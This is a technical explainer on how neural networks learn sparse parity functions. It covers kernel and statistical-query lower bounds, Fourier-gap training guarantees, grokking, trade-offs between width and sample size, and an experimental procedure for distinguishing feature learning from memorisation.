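Reducing the squared error to 0.25 at n = 39 would take at least 137 billion examples. This result is not fully rigorous, because one step of the argument relies on an approximation that Simon and colleagues justify by experiment. The result does not contradict Abbe and colleagues' proof that fixed random features can learn the full parity. The features in that proof have ±1 starting weights, which favour some directions over others, so the resulting kernel is not rotation-invariant.

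### An easier distribution of inputs

Some of the strongest results in favour of neural networks come from changing the inputs so that the relevant bits are easier to find. In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) considered parities with an odd number k of relevant bits. Half of the inputs are uniformly random. In the other half, the relevant bits are all +1 or all −1, with equal probability, and only the distractors are random.

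In the skewed half, every relevant bit equals the label, because k is odd and a product of an odd number of −1s is −1. In the uniform half, no single bit is correlated with the label. Each relevant bit's overall correlation with the label is therefore ½·1 + ½·0 = ½, and each distractor's is 0.

The problem is much easier than a uniform parity when each relevant bit correlates with the label on its own. With n = 40, a learner can compute 40 correlations and keep the largest. In 100 examples, a distractor's correlation typically strays from zero by about 0.1, so the relevant bits usually stand out. On uniform inputs, the learner would have to look at the 9,880 triples instead. In the easier problem, one relevant bit also predicts the label with 75% accuracy, so a score well above 50% no longer shows that a network uses all k bits.

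Daniely and Malach's lower bound concerns fixed features with values between −1 and 1. Let N be the number of features and B the maximum length of the weight vector. If k is at most n/16, then for some subset S

hinge loss ≥ ½ − √N·B / (2ᵏ·√2)

A model that outputs one relevant bit is right on three quarters of the inputs and has a loss of 2 on the rest, so its hinge loss is exactly ½. For large k, the theorem therefore means that fixed features can do little better than this single bit unless N or B is exponentially large. For k = 3, the theorem gives no useful bound. It requires n to be at least 48, and with that many raw input bits as features, the right-hand side is negative even when B = 1.

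The gradient descent guarantee is for a two-layer network with a ReLU capped at 6. In the first step, weight decay exactly cancels the starting weights, so the new weights come only from the gradient. Because the relevant bits are correlated with the label, many hidden units then depend almost entirely on the sum of those bits. Later steps are small and mostly fit the output weights, which combine these units into the zigzag function that a parity requires.

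The guaranteed error becomes small only when the number of hidden units is large compared with k¹⁶, which is 43 million for k = 3. It also requires n to be much larger than the square of the number of units, and each step uses the exact average over all inputs. The theorem separates networks from fixed features by the size and weights of the model, but does not establish how many examples either one needs.

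*Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (Malach, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) uses a much weaker hint. A share α of the inputs has independent bits that average ½ instead of 0, and the rest are uniform. For k = 7, a relevant bit's correlation with the label is α/64, and a distractor's is α/256. Any kernel with p features then has such a small average product with the label that, for some S, its squared error is at least 1 − α − p/C(n,k).

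They trained a ReLU network with 128 hidden units on this problem with n = 128 and k = 7, which gives about 95 billion possible subsets. With α above zero, the network learned the parity, while the bound implies that any kernel with as many features as the network's NTK has an error close to that of a model that always outputs 0. The weak correlation was enough for the network to start learning, but a kernel could gain little more than the correlation itself.

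### Running the baseline

The theorems do not determine accuracy at ordinary sizes, so the experimenter should train a fixed-feature model on the same m examples as the network and score both on the same test strings. There are three common ways to do this.

The simplest fixed-feature model keeps the first layer frozen at its random starting values and trains only the output weights. It has only r features, so with r = 1,000 its average squared error on the (40,3) problem stays above about 0.90 even with unlimited data. It can fail where the NTK succeeds, so it is a weak baseline for large samples.

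The starting biases should also be random rather than zero. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, so a hidden unit without a bias is the sum of a linear function and a function that is the same for x and −x. A three-bit parity is uncorrelated with the first part because it is uncorrelated with every single bit, and with the second because it changes sign when every bit flips. With zero biases, no choice of output weights can therefore reproduce the parity, however many examples there are.

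NTK regression is the better default. For each of the m training inputs, it uses the vector of derivatives of the network's output with respect to every weight and bias, taken at the starting weights. The dot products of these vectors form an m × m matrix K. Solving (K + δI)β = y, where y holds the training labels and δ is a small penalty, gives the predictor's coefficients β. With m = 1,000 this takes little computation. The penalty should be chosen on separate validation examples, because an untuned kernel is a weak baseline.

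The fixed-feature comparison should use the kernel at the starting weights. Malach and colleagues point out that the kernel at the end of training can match the trained network, since by then its features already contain S. They also suggest a network whose output is zero at the start, which can be done by pairing hidden units that cancel out. Otherwise the random starting function becomes an extra feature.

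The third method trains the network but keeps it in the lazy regime by subtracting its starting output, multiplying the result by a large factor c, and dividing the learning rate by c². The optimiser and batches stay the same as in the main experiment. Weight decay must be off because it pulls the weights away from their starting values, and Wei and colleagues note that it breaks the equivalence with the NTK. If the method has worked, the hidden weights have barely moved and the predictions are close to those of NTK regression.

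The baseline's squared error may be above 1, which is worse than always predicting 0. Simon and colleagues found that this happens with functions the kernel learns poorly, because it fits the labels with functions it learns more easily. The baseline may also do slightly better than always predicting 0. Malach and colleagues proved that if gradient descent learns from a starting output of zero, the NTK must have at least a small advantage over always predicting 0. Roughly, if the first gradient is strong enough to move the network, the kernel can use it too. A small advantage for the kernel is therefore not evidence against feature learning.

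The relevant measure is the gap in accuracy between the two models, as Göring and colleagues proposed. On the (40,3) problem with 1,000 examples, a network at 100% and a kernel near 50% would be clear evidence of feature learning. A gap may not appear, however. In Simon and colleagues' experiments, trained networks with four hidden layers of 500 units closely followed NTK regression on several problems, including parities.

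### When the sample is too large

The comparison becomes uninformative as m approaches nᵏ, because the kernel can then learn the parity too. The proven limit stops being useful at smaller m. At n = 40 and k = 3, n³ is 64,000, but the limit falls below 0.5 by 5,000 examples and reaches zero at 9,880. Between 9,880 and 64,000 examples, only the measured baseline can show whether fixed features still fail.

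It is easy to pass this point by accident when training on fresh batches. A run with batches of 32 uses 64,000 examples after 2,000 steps, and the baseline must get the same number. Many of the runs in Barak and colleagues' experiments used far more examples than there were possible subsets, so the limit based on m does not apply to them.

For narrow networks, the argument can also be made from the number of parameters. The NTK has one feature per parameter, so its predictor also lies in a space with no more dimensions than the network has parameters. Barak and colleagues' networks with 10 ReLU units learned parities with n = 30 and k = 3. Such a network has 320 parameters, including biases, and there are 4,060 possible triples, so the average squared error of its NTK is at least 0.92 regardless of the number of training examples. A network of that size that fits the ±1 labels closely must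 have changed its features. The default network for the (40,3) problem has 1,000 hidden units and 42,000 parameters, more than four times the number of triples, so there the evidence has to come from a small sample.

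## How gradient descent finds the relevant bits

A network that beats the fixed-feature baseline on a uniform parity must have found S, although no single bit or incomplete set of relevant bits correlates with the label. In 2022 Barak and colleagues showed that the first gradient is already slightly different for relevant bits than for distractors, because each ReLU unit is on for some inputs and off for others.

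### The first gradient of one hidden unit

Consider a single ReLU unit with no bias, an odd number n of inputs, and weights that all start at 1. The unit is on when more than half of the input bits are +1. Let the loss be minus the product of the label y and the unit's output. Gradient descent then changes weight i in proportion to the average, over all inputs, of

y · xᵢ · on(x)

where on(x) is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off.

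The label y is the product of the k bits in S. If bit i is relevant, multiplying y by xᵢ cancels that bit, so y·xᵢ is the product of the other k − 1 relevant bits. If bit i is a distractor, y·xᵢ is a product of k + 1 bits. The average of y·xᵢ·on(x) is therefore a Fourier coefficient of on(x). Its order, the number of bits in the parity, is k − 1 for relevant bits and k + 1 for distractors.

We can work through the case n = 5, k = 2 and S = {1, 2} by hand. Let the majority function Maj(x) be +1 if most bits are +1 and −1 otherwise. Then on(x) = ½ + ½·Maj(x).

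For the first weight, y·x₁ = x₂, so the coefficient is the average of x₂·Maj(x). x₂ determines the majority only when the other four bits split two against two, which happens in 6 of their 16 settings. The majority then equals x₂, so the product is 1. In the other settings x₂ has no effect on the majority, so the product averages zero. The coefficient is therefore 6/16, or 3/8.

For the third weight, y·x₃ = x₁x₂x₃. Bit 1 again matters only when the other four bits tie, so we need the average of x₂x₃ over the ties. In a tie, exactly one of the other three bits equals x₂, so x₂x₃ is +1 a third of the time and averages −1/3. The coefficient is 3/8 · (−1/3) = −1/8.

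| Weight | Kind of bit | y·xᵢ | Coefficient of Maj | Coefficient of on(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁, w₂ | relevant | the other relevant bit | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| w₃, w₄, w₅ | distractor | x₁x₂xᵢ | −1/8 | −1/16 |

With a learning rate of 1, the first step raises the two relevant weights from 1 to 1.1875 and lowers the other three to 0.9375. The relevant and irrelevant weights change differently because a ReLU unit's on/off switch is a weighted sum of many parities, including the useful ones.

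Barak and colleagues call the difference in size a Fourier gap. A function has a Fourier gap of γ at S if its coefficient on every (k − 1)-bit subset of S is larger in absolute value, by at least γ, than its coefficient on every set made of S and one more bit. In the example, the gap of on(x) is 3/16 − 1/16 = 1/8. If every entry of a measured gradient is within γ/2 of its true average, the k largest entries in absolute value are those of the relevant bits.

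If the weights start at +1 or −1 at random instead of all at +1, the signs of the coefficients change but their sizes do not, so every hidden unit has the same gap.

### How many examples the gap requires

The squared Fourier coefficients of the majority function sum to 1. By symmetry, the C(n, k−1) coefficients of order k − 1 are equal, so each is at most 1/√C(n, k−1), which shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2). Barak and colleagues proved that for even k the majority function's gap is at least 0.03·(n−1)^(−(k−1)/2), so the gap shrinks no faster than that rate. An average over B random examples has a typical error of about 1/√B. To bring that error below the gap, B must be about n^(k−1), times a factor of log n so that all n entries are accurate at once.

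The relevant entries are (n−k)/(k−1) times as large as the distractor entries, or about 12 times when n = 41 and k = 4. Both are tiny next to the sampling error, so they are hard to tell apart. The table gives the exact sizes of both for a ±1 unit with 41 inputs, and the batch size at which the typical error equals half the gap between them.

| Relevant bits | Relevant entry | Distractor entry | Examples |
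|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.0016 | about 540 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.00013 | about 920,000 |
| 6 | 0.00013 | 0.00002 | about 160 million |

Finding all the bits reliably takes several times more. The rule n^(k−1) also leaves out constants, and at k = 4 it gives only about 69,000.

The table skips odd k because its entries would all be zero. When k is odd, k − 1 and k + 1 are even. Flipping every input bit reverses the majority but leaves a product of an even number of bits unchanged, so the contributions of each input and its opposite cancel. A bias breaks this symmetry by changing the threshold at which the unit switches on. With n = 7, k = 3 and a bias of −2, the unit is on when at least five bits are +1, and the entries are 5/128 for relevant bits and −3/128 for distractors. Barak and colleagues found that some of their set-ups fail on odd k without biases, so a network for the (40,3)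 problem needs biases, as does its baseline.

The gap between relevant and irrelevant gradient entries depends on how many inputs a unit reads. Singh and colleagues analysed smooth units that each read only s of the n bits, and found that the entries for relevant bits are about s^(−(k−1)/2), which is much larger when s is small. A smaller s requires a wider network, because for every relevant bit some unit has to read all the other relevant bits. About (n/s)^(k−1)·log n units are enough.

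### The statistical query bound

Kearns's 1998 hardness result for parities applies to learners in the statistical query (SQ) model, which never see individual examples. Instead, a learner chooses a function of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives its average over the data with an error of up to τ. Noisy gradient descent fits this model because each entry of the gradient is such an average.

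The proof counts how many subsets each query can rule out. Suppose the learner receives, for every query, the average it would have got if the labels were coin flips. That answer is accurate enough for every parity whose correlation with the query is at most τ. As in the limit on fixed features, the squares of one query's correlations with all parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² correlations can exceed τ, and each query rules out at most 1/τ² subsets. To single out S, the number of queries divided by τ² must be at least on the order of C(n,k), which grows as nᵏ for fixed k.

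Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, restated the bound for networks. Let P be the number of parameters, T the number of steps and δ a probability. If

P·T / (τ²·δ) ≤ ½·C(n,k)

then for some k-bit parity, with probability at least 1 − δ over the starting weights, the first T settings of the weights are independent of S. A precision of τ takes about 1/τ² examples. A learner can therefore meet the requirement with more parameters, more steps, more examples, or a willingness to succeed only rarely.

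The bound of nᵏ queries is compatible with a sample size of n^(k−1) because each example contributes to the gradient of all n weights of a unit. Training a network whose width does not depend on n therefore uses about n queries per example.

In practice, the bound does not limit training on small problems. The default network for the (40,3) problem has 42,000 parameters, and half of C(40,3) is 4,940, so a single step satisfies the bound. It describes how the required computation grows with n and k.

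The proof also covers only learners limited to inexact averages. A learner that can look at individual clean examples can treat parity as a system of linear equations and solve it by Gaussian elimination, with about n examples and n³ operations. The proof allows the errors in the averages to be adversarial, but Shoshani and Shamir point out that the errors of SGD are random. In October 2026, Singh and colleagues described it as an open question whether ordinary SGD on small batches can use information in single examples to do better than the SQ scaling.

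### Two training procedures with proofs

Barak and colleagues used the Fourier gap to prove a complete training guarantee for two-layer ReLU networks, for even k and odd n. They set the starting weights to ±1 and pair the output weights so that the network initially outputs zero.

1. The first step uses a batch of about nᵏ examples. As in Daniely and Malach's proof, weight decay cancels the starting weights and leaves only a scaled copy of the gradient. The relevant weights have size about 1/(2k), and the distractor weights are much smaller.
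2. In some units, the starting weights on the k relevant bits all have the same sign, and that sign suits the unit's output weight. These units now respond almost only to the sum of the relevant bits. With about k·2ᵏ units, times a logarithm, there are enough of them with different biases.
3. All later steps train only the output weights.

The batch is n times larger than the n^(k−1) examples needed to identify S because the errors on the n − k distractor weights add up in the unit's weighted sum. Each error therefore has to be smaller by a factor of about √n, which takes n times as many examples.

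The width does not depend on n, and for k = 4 and a target loss of 0.1 it is about 370 units. The number of steps grows as n in the short form of the theorem and as n² in the full form, so training uses between n^(k+1) and n^(k+2) fresh examples, most of them to fit the output weights. The constants are also far from practical, since at k = 4 the theorem requires more than ten million input bits.

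*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduced the total number of examples to about n^(k−1), which matches the SQ bound up to logarithmic factors. It replaced ReLU with the function zᵏ. With this activation, the average gradient entry for a relevant bit is proportional to k! times the product of the unit's other relevant weights. For a distractor it is exactly zero, because (w·x)^(k−1) contains no product of k + 1 different bits.

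They also used sign SGD, which moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction of its gradient entry, and ignores entries below a threshold. The hidden weights start at ±1, the output weights are ±1 and never change, and weight decay pulls every hidden weight towards zero at each step. Three things can then happen to a weight:

- In about half of the units, the output weight equals the product of the starting signs on the relevant bits. In these units the gradient pushes the relevant weights outward by exactly as much as weight decay pulls them in, so they stay at ±1.
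- In the other units, both forces push the relevant weights towards zero.
- Distractor weights in all units feel only weight decay, and shrink by a constant factor at every step.

After a number of steps proportional to log n, only the relevant weights of the first group are left. For k = 2 there are four sign patterns, and their combined output is

(x₁ + x₂)² + (−x₁ − x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² − (−x₁ + x₂)² = 8x₁x₂

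which has the sign of the label on every input. Feature learning here consists of erasing the distractors from units that already had usable weights on the relevant bits.

The result depends on the designer knowing k, because the exponent in zᵏ has to match the parity. Sign SGD updates each weight separately, and Kou and colleagues acknowledge that it might lose its advantage if the data came in a different coordinate system.

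Their experiments are small. Average test accuracy was 99.7% for n = 8 and k = 2, 97.8% for n = 16 and k = 3, and 96.9% for n = 20 and k = 4. The last experiment used at least 204,800 examples, more than n⁴ = 160,000, so a fixed kernel might have learned the same parity. The experiments support the account of which weights survive but do not test the claimed sample size.

### Experiments with fresh data

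In 2022, Barak and colleagues trained networks that were much closer to ordinary practice than those in the theorems. Every batch contained new random strings, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorise. Of the fifteen configurations, six were two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 units and either ReLU or zᵏ as the activation. Eight had a single hidden unit with an unusual activation, such as a sine wave or a zigzag. The last was a PolyNet, which multiplies k weighted sums together.

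All fifteen met the lenient success criterion of 5 perfect runs out of 25 with uniform, Gaussian and ±1 starting weights and with three different loss functions. A transformer and networks with only k hidden units met it only with batches of at least 16.

Barak and colleagues recorded the time to success in a million training runs to test whether the weights wander at random until they hit on the right subset. A random search is most likely to finish at the first step, and less likely at each later one. If a learner guessed one of the 9,880 triples of the (40,3) problem at every step, about 10,000 runs in a million would finish within 100 steps. The recorded times had a long tail of slow runs but no successes near the start.

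Two other observations count against random search. Training times were similar across runs that started from the same weights but received different examples, and very different across runs with different starting weights. The probability that random starting weights are close to a solution is also exponentially small in n, so a random search through weight space should take exponentially long, but the measured times grew much more slowly. This evidence rules out a search without memory, but it does not by itself show that a Fourier gap drives the learning. The theorems and direct measurements of the gap are better evidence for that.

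### Why accuracy stays flat for so long

In nearly all of these runs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose quickly. Barak and colleagues explained the plateau with a simplified network, the disjoint-PolyNet. It divides the n bits into k equal blocks, each containing exactly one relevant bit, then computes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the k sums.

Suppose all weights start at 1 and training follows the exact average gradient in very small steps. The distractor weights have a gradient of zero and stay at 1. Each relevant weight v grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights, and they are all equal, so

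dv/dt = v^(k−1)

For k = 3 the solution is v = 1/(1 − t), with time scaled so that v becomes infinite at t = 1. v grows slowly at first and much faster as t approaches 1, because each relevant weight speeds up the growth of the others.

Accuracy depends on whether v outweighs the distractors in its block. In a block of 100 bits, the 99 distractors add up to about 10 in absolute value. The product has the wrong sign whenever the distractors flip the sign of an odd number of blocks. The table uses this calculation for n = 300 and k = 3.

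| Share of training time | Relevant weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 50.2% |
| 75% | 4 | 51.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 66% |
| 95% | 20 | 94% |
| 98% | 50 | 100% |

The relevant weights have doubled by the halfway point and doubled again by the three-quarter point, but accuracy has hardly changed. With k = 4 and blocks of the same size, accuracy first passes 51% after 96% of the training time. Barak and colleagues proved more generally that, for k ≥ 3, the time between the error first dropping below 49% and reaching zero is at most about (n/k)^(1−k/2) of the total time needed to reach zero error, so this fraction approaches zero as n grows.

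The weights can therefore make steady progress while accuracy stays flat, and experimenters can track that progress by measuring how far the weights have moved. The plateau does not always occur, however, since networks with 1,000 units and the activation zᵏ improved from the start when the batches were large.

### Where the theory stops

None of the theorems covers the default test. The table compares their conditions, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on k or on the target error.

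| Setting | Hidden layer | Starting weights | Batch | Total examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU theorem | ReLU, even k only | ±1 | nᵏ | n^(k+1) to n^(k+2) |
| Sign SGD theorem | zᵏ | ±1 | n^(k−1) | n^(k−1) |
| Disjoint-PolyNet theorem for SGD | Product of k sums | ±1 | Any size | (n/k)^(2k−1), one per step |
| Default test | ReLU, k = 3 | Usually Gaussian or uniform | 32 | 1,000, reused |

When the starting weights are ±1, all Fourier coefficients of the same order have the same size, given by an exact formula. With Gaussian weights, the coefficients vary from unit to unit, and Barak and colleagues could not prove that the relevant ones are large enough. They computed the gaps exactly for n = 15 by summing over all inputs, and found gaps comparable to the majority function's in a reasonable share of random starts. Their measure was slightly weaker than a full Fourier gap because it required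 only the strongest relevant bit to stand out from the distractors.

For large k, the type of initialization matters a great deal. The majority function's coefficient on the full parity shrinks only as about 1/√n for odd n, whereas Shoshani and Shamir proved that with Gaussian weights the typical coefficient shrinks exponentially in k. Their bound is above 1 for k = 3 and k = 4, so it is consistent with the success of Gaussian initialization on small parities.

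The ReLU theorem assumes a first batch large enough to reveal S in one step, but real networks learn with batches of 32 or even 1. The disjoint-PolyNet theorem holds for any batch size, but its bound has a much larger exponent. For k = 3, it guarantees success after about (n/3)⁵ steps, and only for the half of random starts where the product of the relevant weights is positive.

Large and small batches may also behave in qualitatively different ways. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) studies parities whose inputs form a random walk, so each string resembles the one before it. It proves that a training method designed for such sequences learns any k-bit parity in a number of steps proportional to n. Its lower bound for standard losses covers only large batches, so it does not apply to the paper's experiments on a 5-bit parity with n = 50, which used a batch size of one.

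Barak and colleagues suggest that training time grows more steeply on larger problems because SGD moves the weights before it has averaged enough gradients to identify the relevant bits. Successive gradients are then computed at different weights, so averaging them no longer gives one precise estimate. Keeping the weights at their initial values until enough gradients have been averaged, which amounts to using a larger batch, would follow the mechanism more closely. But moving the weights can also help. In ten runs with a single sine-wave unit, the Fourier gap grew during training.

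Singh and colleagues likewise suspect that SGD with a constant learning rate uses weak correlations less efficiently than plain averaging, and suggest lowering the learning rate over time, averaging the weights or increasing the batch size. They also tested the scaling for k = 3 by summing the hidden layer's effective width over all training steps until the network learned the parity. The sum grew roughly as n², in line with n^(k−1). Their problems had only 5 to 11 input bits, so the result does not show what happens at the larger sizes where the exponent rises.

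## Setting the sample size, width and training time

A test for memorisation has to reuse one fixed training set, so the experimenter must choose the number of examples, the number of hidden units and the training time. These choices interact. For example, a network that has only memorised its 1,000 examples after 10,000 steps may learn the rule by step 100,000, or sooner if it has more hidden units.

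### The range of useful sample sizes

Five sample sizes matter for the (40,3) problem.

| Examples | What happens at this size |
|---|---|
| 14 | There are just enough labels to tell all the triples apart |
| 1,000 | Merrill and colleagues used this size in 2023, and later experiments copied it |
| 1,600 | This is n², the theoretical scale at which one hidden unit's gradient reveals S, ignoring constants |
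| 9,880 | This is the number of triples, where the proven limit on fixed features runs out |
| 64,000 | This is n³, the scale at which a kernel can learn the parity too |

No learner can reliably find S from fewer than 14 examples, because 13 labels can form only 8,192 different patterns, too few to distinguish 9,880 triples. A network's failure at those sizes is therefore uninformative. With 64,000 or more examples, a kernel may succeed as well, so a network's success is not evidence of feature learning. Only sample sizes between these can distinguish feature learning from memorisation. The clearest evidence comes from about 100 to 5,000 examples, because the proven limit on fixed features is weak above that.

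### Grokking

In 2022 Barak and colleagues trained a network with 100 ReLU units on fixed training sets, using the hinge loss, batches of 32 and a learning rate of 0.1. They varied only the sample size and the weight decay. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose together. With too little, the network never learned the rule. At sizes in between, the network fitted its training set early, but test accuracy stayed at chance until it jumped much later.

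This delayed jump is called grokking, a term that Power and colleagues introduced in 2022 for networks trained on small algorithmic data sets. A network with a perfect training score and a chance-level test score may therefore still learn the parity if training continues.

In these runs, stronger weight decay widened the range of sample sizes at which the network eventually generalised, but beyond some strength the network could no longer fit even its training data.

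The hinge loss helps explain why weight decay matters so much after the network has fitted its data. Once the network classifies every example correctly by the required margin, only weight decay changes the weights. It shrinks them until some examples fall back inside the margin and contribute to the gradient again. The weights therefore keep changing long after training accuracy reaches 100%, and solutions that need less total weight have an advantage. If the decay is too strong, it shrinks the weights faster than the weak early gradients can build them up.

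Weight decay also sets a time scale. In the usual implementation of SGD, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.01, that is 0.1% per step, which would halve a weight in about 700 steps if nothing opposed it. With a tenth of the weight decay, halving would take about 7,000 steps.

In 2025, *A simple mean field model of feature learning* reported experiments with n = 35, k = 4 and 512 ReLU units, trained by gradient descent on the whole training set with weight decay and added noise. With 100 examples, the network's output was essentially uncorrelated with the parity. The correlation rose abruptly at a critical size below 1,000, while the corresponding fixed-feature model improved only gradually. The network learned from far fewer examples than the 52,360 possible subsets of four bits.

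In the simplified theory that accompanies these experiments, a network trained on fewer samples than a critical number has only one stable state, in which it has learned nothing. Such a network would benefit from more data but not from more training. A moderate amount of noise lowered this critical number.

### A budget of width, time, data and luck

The most detailed study of these trade-offs is from 2023. Edelman and colleagues treated the statistical query bound as a budget with four parts. Ignoring logarithms, a network with P parameters that trains for T steps on m examples can learn every k-bit parity with a probability above δ only if

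P·T·m / δ > ½·C(n,k)

Simple searches for the right triple show how one resource can replace another:

- Checking the 9,880 triples one at a time takes thousands of steps but only about 20 examples.
- Checking them all in parallel takes one step, but needs a unit for every triple.
- Checking a random tenth of them costs a tenth as much and misses the right triple nine times out of ten.

None of these methods is gradient descent, and the bound only establishes what is impossible, so neither shows whether ordinary training can trade width for data.

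### Trading width for data

Edelman and colleagues proved that gradient descent can make this exchange if each hidden unit starts with sparse weights, set to 1 on s randomly chosen inputs and 0 on the rest. Training can then change all the weights.

A unit that reads fewer inputs has a larger Fourier gap but is less likely to read all the relevant ones. For n = 41 and k = 4, a unit that reads every input needs about 920,000 examples. By the same calculation, a unit that reads 17 inputs, including the four relevant ones, needs about 79,000. Only about one in 43 of the units that read 17 inputs includes all four relevant ones, so the network has to be wide enough to contain several such units.

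The table shows how the requirements grow with n, leaving out logarithms and factors that depend only on k or on the target error.

| Inputs that each unit reads at the start | Width | Examples | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of all n | Independent of n | n^(k+1) | Low test loss after training |
| A fixed number, much larger than k | n^k | n² | Low test loss after training |
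| s, fewer than k | n^s | n^(k−s−1) | Part of the network approximates the parity after one step |

Edelman and colleagues note that setting small gradient entries to zero would remove the n² in the second row and leave only a logarithm of n.

In the third row, a lucky unit starts with s of the relevant bits and no distractors, so training only has to find the remaining k − s. The result is partial because it covers a single step, which also puts a tiny weight on all other inputs, and does not prove that further training learns the parity. It also requires k and s to be even.

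The same counting is still useful for the default problem. If each unit starts with two non-zero weights, the chance that both are on relevant bits is 3 in 780, or 1 in 260. A network with 1,000 units therefore starts with about four units that need only one more relevant bit.

### The 2023 experiments

To see whether ordinary training makes the same exchange, Edelman and colleagues trained about 200,000 two-layer ReLU networks. All of them used batches of 32, a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.01. These settings varied:

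- n from 50 to 300, with k = 3 or 4;
- training sets of 100 to 1,000,000 examples, plus runs on fresh data;
- widths from 10 to 100,000;
- standard dense starting weights, or "two-hot" ones with two non-zero weights per unit.

They trained 50 networks for each combination. A run counted as a success if its error on 10,000 held-out strings fell to 10% or less within 100,000 steps. With 1,000 training examples and a batch size of 32, 100,000 steps amount to 3,200 passes through the data.

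Wide networks learned parities from far fewer than nᵏ examples. At a given sample size, increasing the width never lowered the success rate, apart from small drops, such as 98% to 96%, that chance variation would explain. At some sample sizes, increasing the width alone raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. Wider networks also needed fewer training steps.

The widest networks were the most likely to learn the parity rule from a small sample, even though capacity bounds weaken as a network grows. With n = 50, a network with 100,000 units has more than five million weights, enough to fit any labelling of a million examples. Capacity alone therefore can't predict whether a network will memorise.

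Two-hot starting weights raised the success rate and reduced the number of examples and the training time needed. They also worked on some larger inputs where dense weights failed. In smaller searches, two non-zero weights per unit worked best for networks of at least 1,000 units, though Edelman and colleagues say they do not fully understand why.

Two-hot starting weights can weaken a test of feature learning. With n = 40 and k = 2 there are 780 possible pairs of inputs, so a network with 1,000 units probably starts with at least one unit connected to exactly the right pair, and training would only have to select that unit. Dense starting weights are the better default, and an experiment that uses two-hot weights should give the fixed-feature baseline the same ones.

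As the training set grew, some networks began to succeed, then failed at larger sizes, and succeeded again once the training set was very large. Two-hot weights reduced this effect but did not remove it, and it disappeared at larger widths. Edelman and colleagues did not try to explain it, but they found that the sizes at which it happened were sensitive to weight decay. An experimenter therefore can't rely on binary search to find the smallest workable sample, because a network that fails at one size may succeed at a smaller one.

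A smaller experiment supports the idea that learning depends on a few lucky units. Edelman and colleagues trained a network with 100 two-hot units on fresh examples of the (50,5) problem and kept only the five units with the largest final weights. They reset these units to their original starting weights and trained them alone. The five units learned quickly, whereas most sets of five units with new random starting weights did not, so the original starting weights were unusually good.

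### Why width matters more with a fixed training set

In 2022, Barak and colleagues reached a seemingly different conclusion. They trained networks with 1 to 3,000,000 hidden units on parities with k = 3 and n = 30, 40 or 50, with 1,000 runs in each setting. The number of steps needed to learn the parity levelled off at large widths, whereas a random search would be about a thousand times faster with a thousand times as many units. Beyond that point, the main benefit of extra width was that very slow runs became rarer.

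Those networks were trained on 128 new examples at every step, while the 2023 result concerns fixed training sets. With fresh data, sampling errors average out as training continues, so even a unit with a small Fourier gap can eventually pick out the relevant bits. Training time then depends mostly on how long it takes to amplify the signal, and adding units does little to shorten that time.

Further passes over a fixed training set do not reduce the error in the gradient estimate, because they reuse the same examples. For the (40,3) problem, a unit with starting weights of ±1 and the most favourable bias has gradient entries of about 0.006 for the relevant bits. The typical error in an average over 1,000 examples is about 0.012, twice as large. Most individual units therefore can't identify S from these examples at the start of training.

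A wider network is more likely to have some units with a stronger signal. With dense random weights, the gradient entry for a relevant bit is roughly proportional to the product of the unit's other two relevant weights. If the weights are uniformly distributed, that product can be up to three times its typical size. Edelman and colleagues explain width as a parallel search, which they proved only for sparse starting weights but believe extends to dense ones.

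Width can therefore determine whether a network learns at all from a small fixed sample, even though it does not speed up learning proportionally on fresh data. In both sets of experiments, wider networks learned somewhat faster. The main difference is that training steps were limited in the 2022 experiments and examples were limited in the 2023 ones.

In October 2026 Singh and colleagues reported a limit to the benefit of greater effective width. On the (10,3) problem, they varied the scale of the starting weights and the weight decay, both of which affect effective width without adding units. As effective width increased, networks kept fitting their training data faster, but the time they took to generalise stopped falling beyond a certain point and then rose.

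The suggested explanation is that the output layer can fit the training set on its own once the effective width is about as large as the number of examples. The network's training errors then vanish before they have changed the hidden layer. The runs with stronger weight decay came closest to the best possible training times.

This problem has only 1,024 possible inputs, and the explanation is still a hypothesis. It is compatible with the 2023 experiments, which added units without changing the scale of the starting weights or the weight decay. Even so, it is a reason to keep weight decay on and the starting weights modest when widening a network.

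### A procedure for the default problem

The following plan is for n = 40 and k = 3, with dense starting weights and the same batch size, learning rate and weight decay as in the 2023 experiments.

1. Train five networks with 1,000 units on fresh batches. If they do not learn the parity within 100,000 steps, the settings need fixing before any failure on a fixed set means much.
2. Train on fixed sets of 100, 200, 300, 600, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 examples, at widths of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. With five runs per combination this takes 160 runs. Each run should have new starting weights and a new training set, since a small sample can be lucky or unlucky too.
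3. Train the NTK baseline on the same sets.
4. Where some runs succeed and others fail, increase the number of runs to at least 25. A setting that succeeds 20% of the time will fail five times in a row in about a third of cases, but 25 times in a row in fewer than one case in 200.
5. Near that boundary, repeat the runs with weight decay of 0, 0.003 and 0.03. If the boundary moves a lot, the smallest workable sample is a property of the training settings as much as of the network.

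The network of width 10 is a useful control because it has only about 420 parameters and little capacity to memorise the larger samples. Step 2 needs the whole grid because success does not always increase with sample size.

Training and test accuracy should both be recorded throughout, since the final values do not distinguish grokking from immediate learning.

| Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Result |
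|---|---|---|
| Rises to about 100% | Rises with it to at least 90% | Learned the rule without delay |
| Reaches about 100% early | Stays near 50%, then rises to at least 90% | Grokked |
| Reaches about 100% | Below 60% at the end | Memorised, within the time allowed |
| Stays near 50% | Stays near 50% | Did not train |

The 60% threshold allows for the advantage that stored neighbours give, about five percentage points with 1,000 examples. A run that ends between 60% and 90% may be in the middle of its jump and needs more training time.

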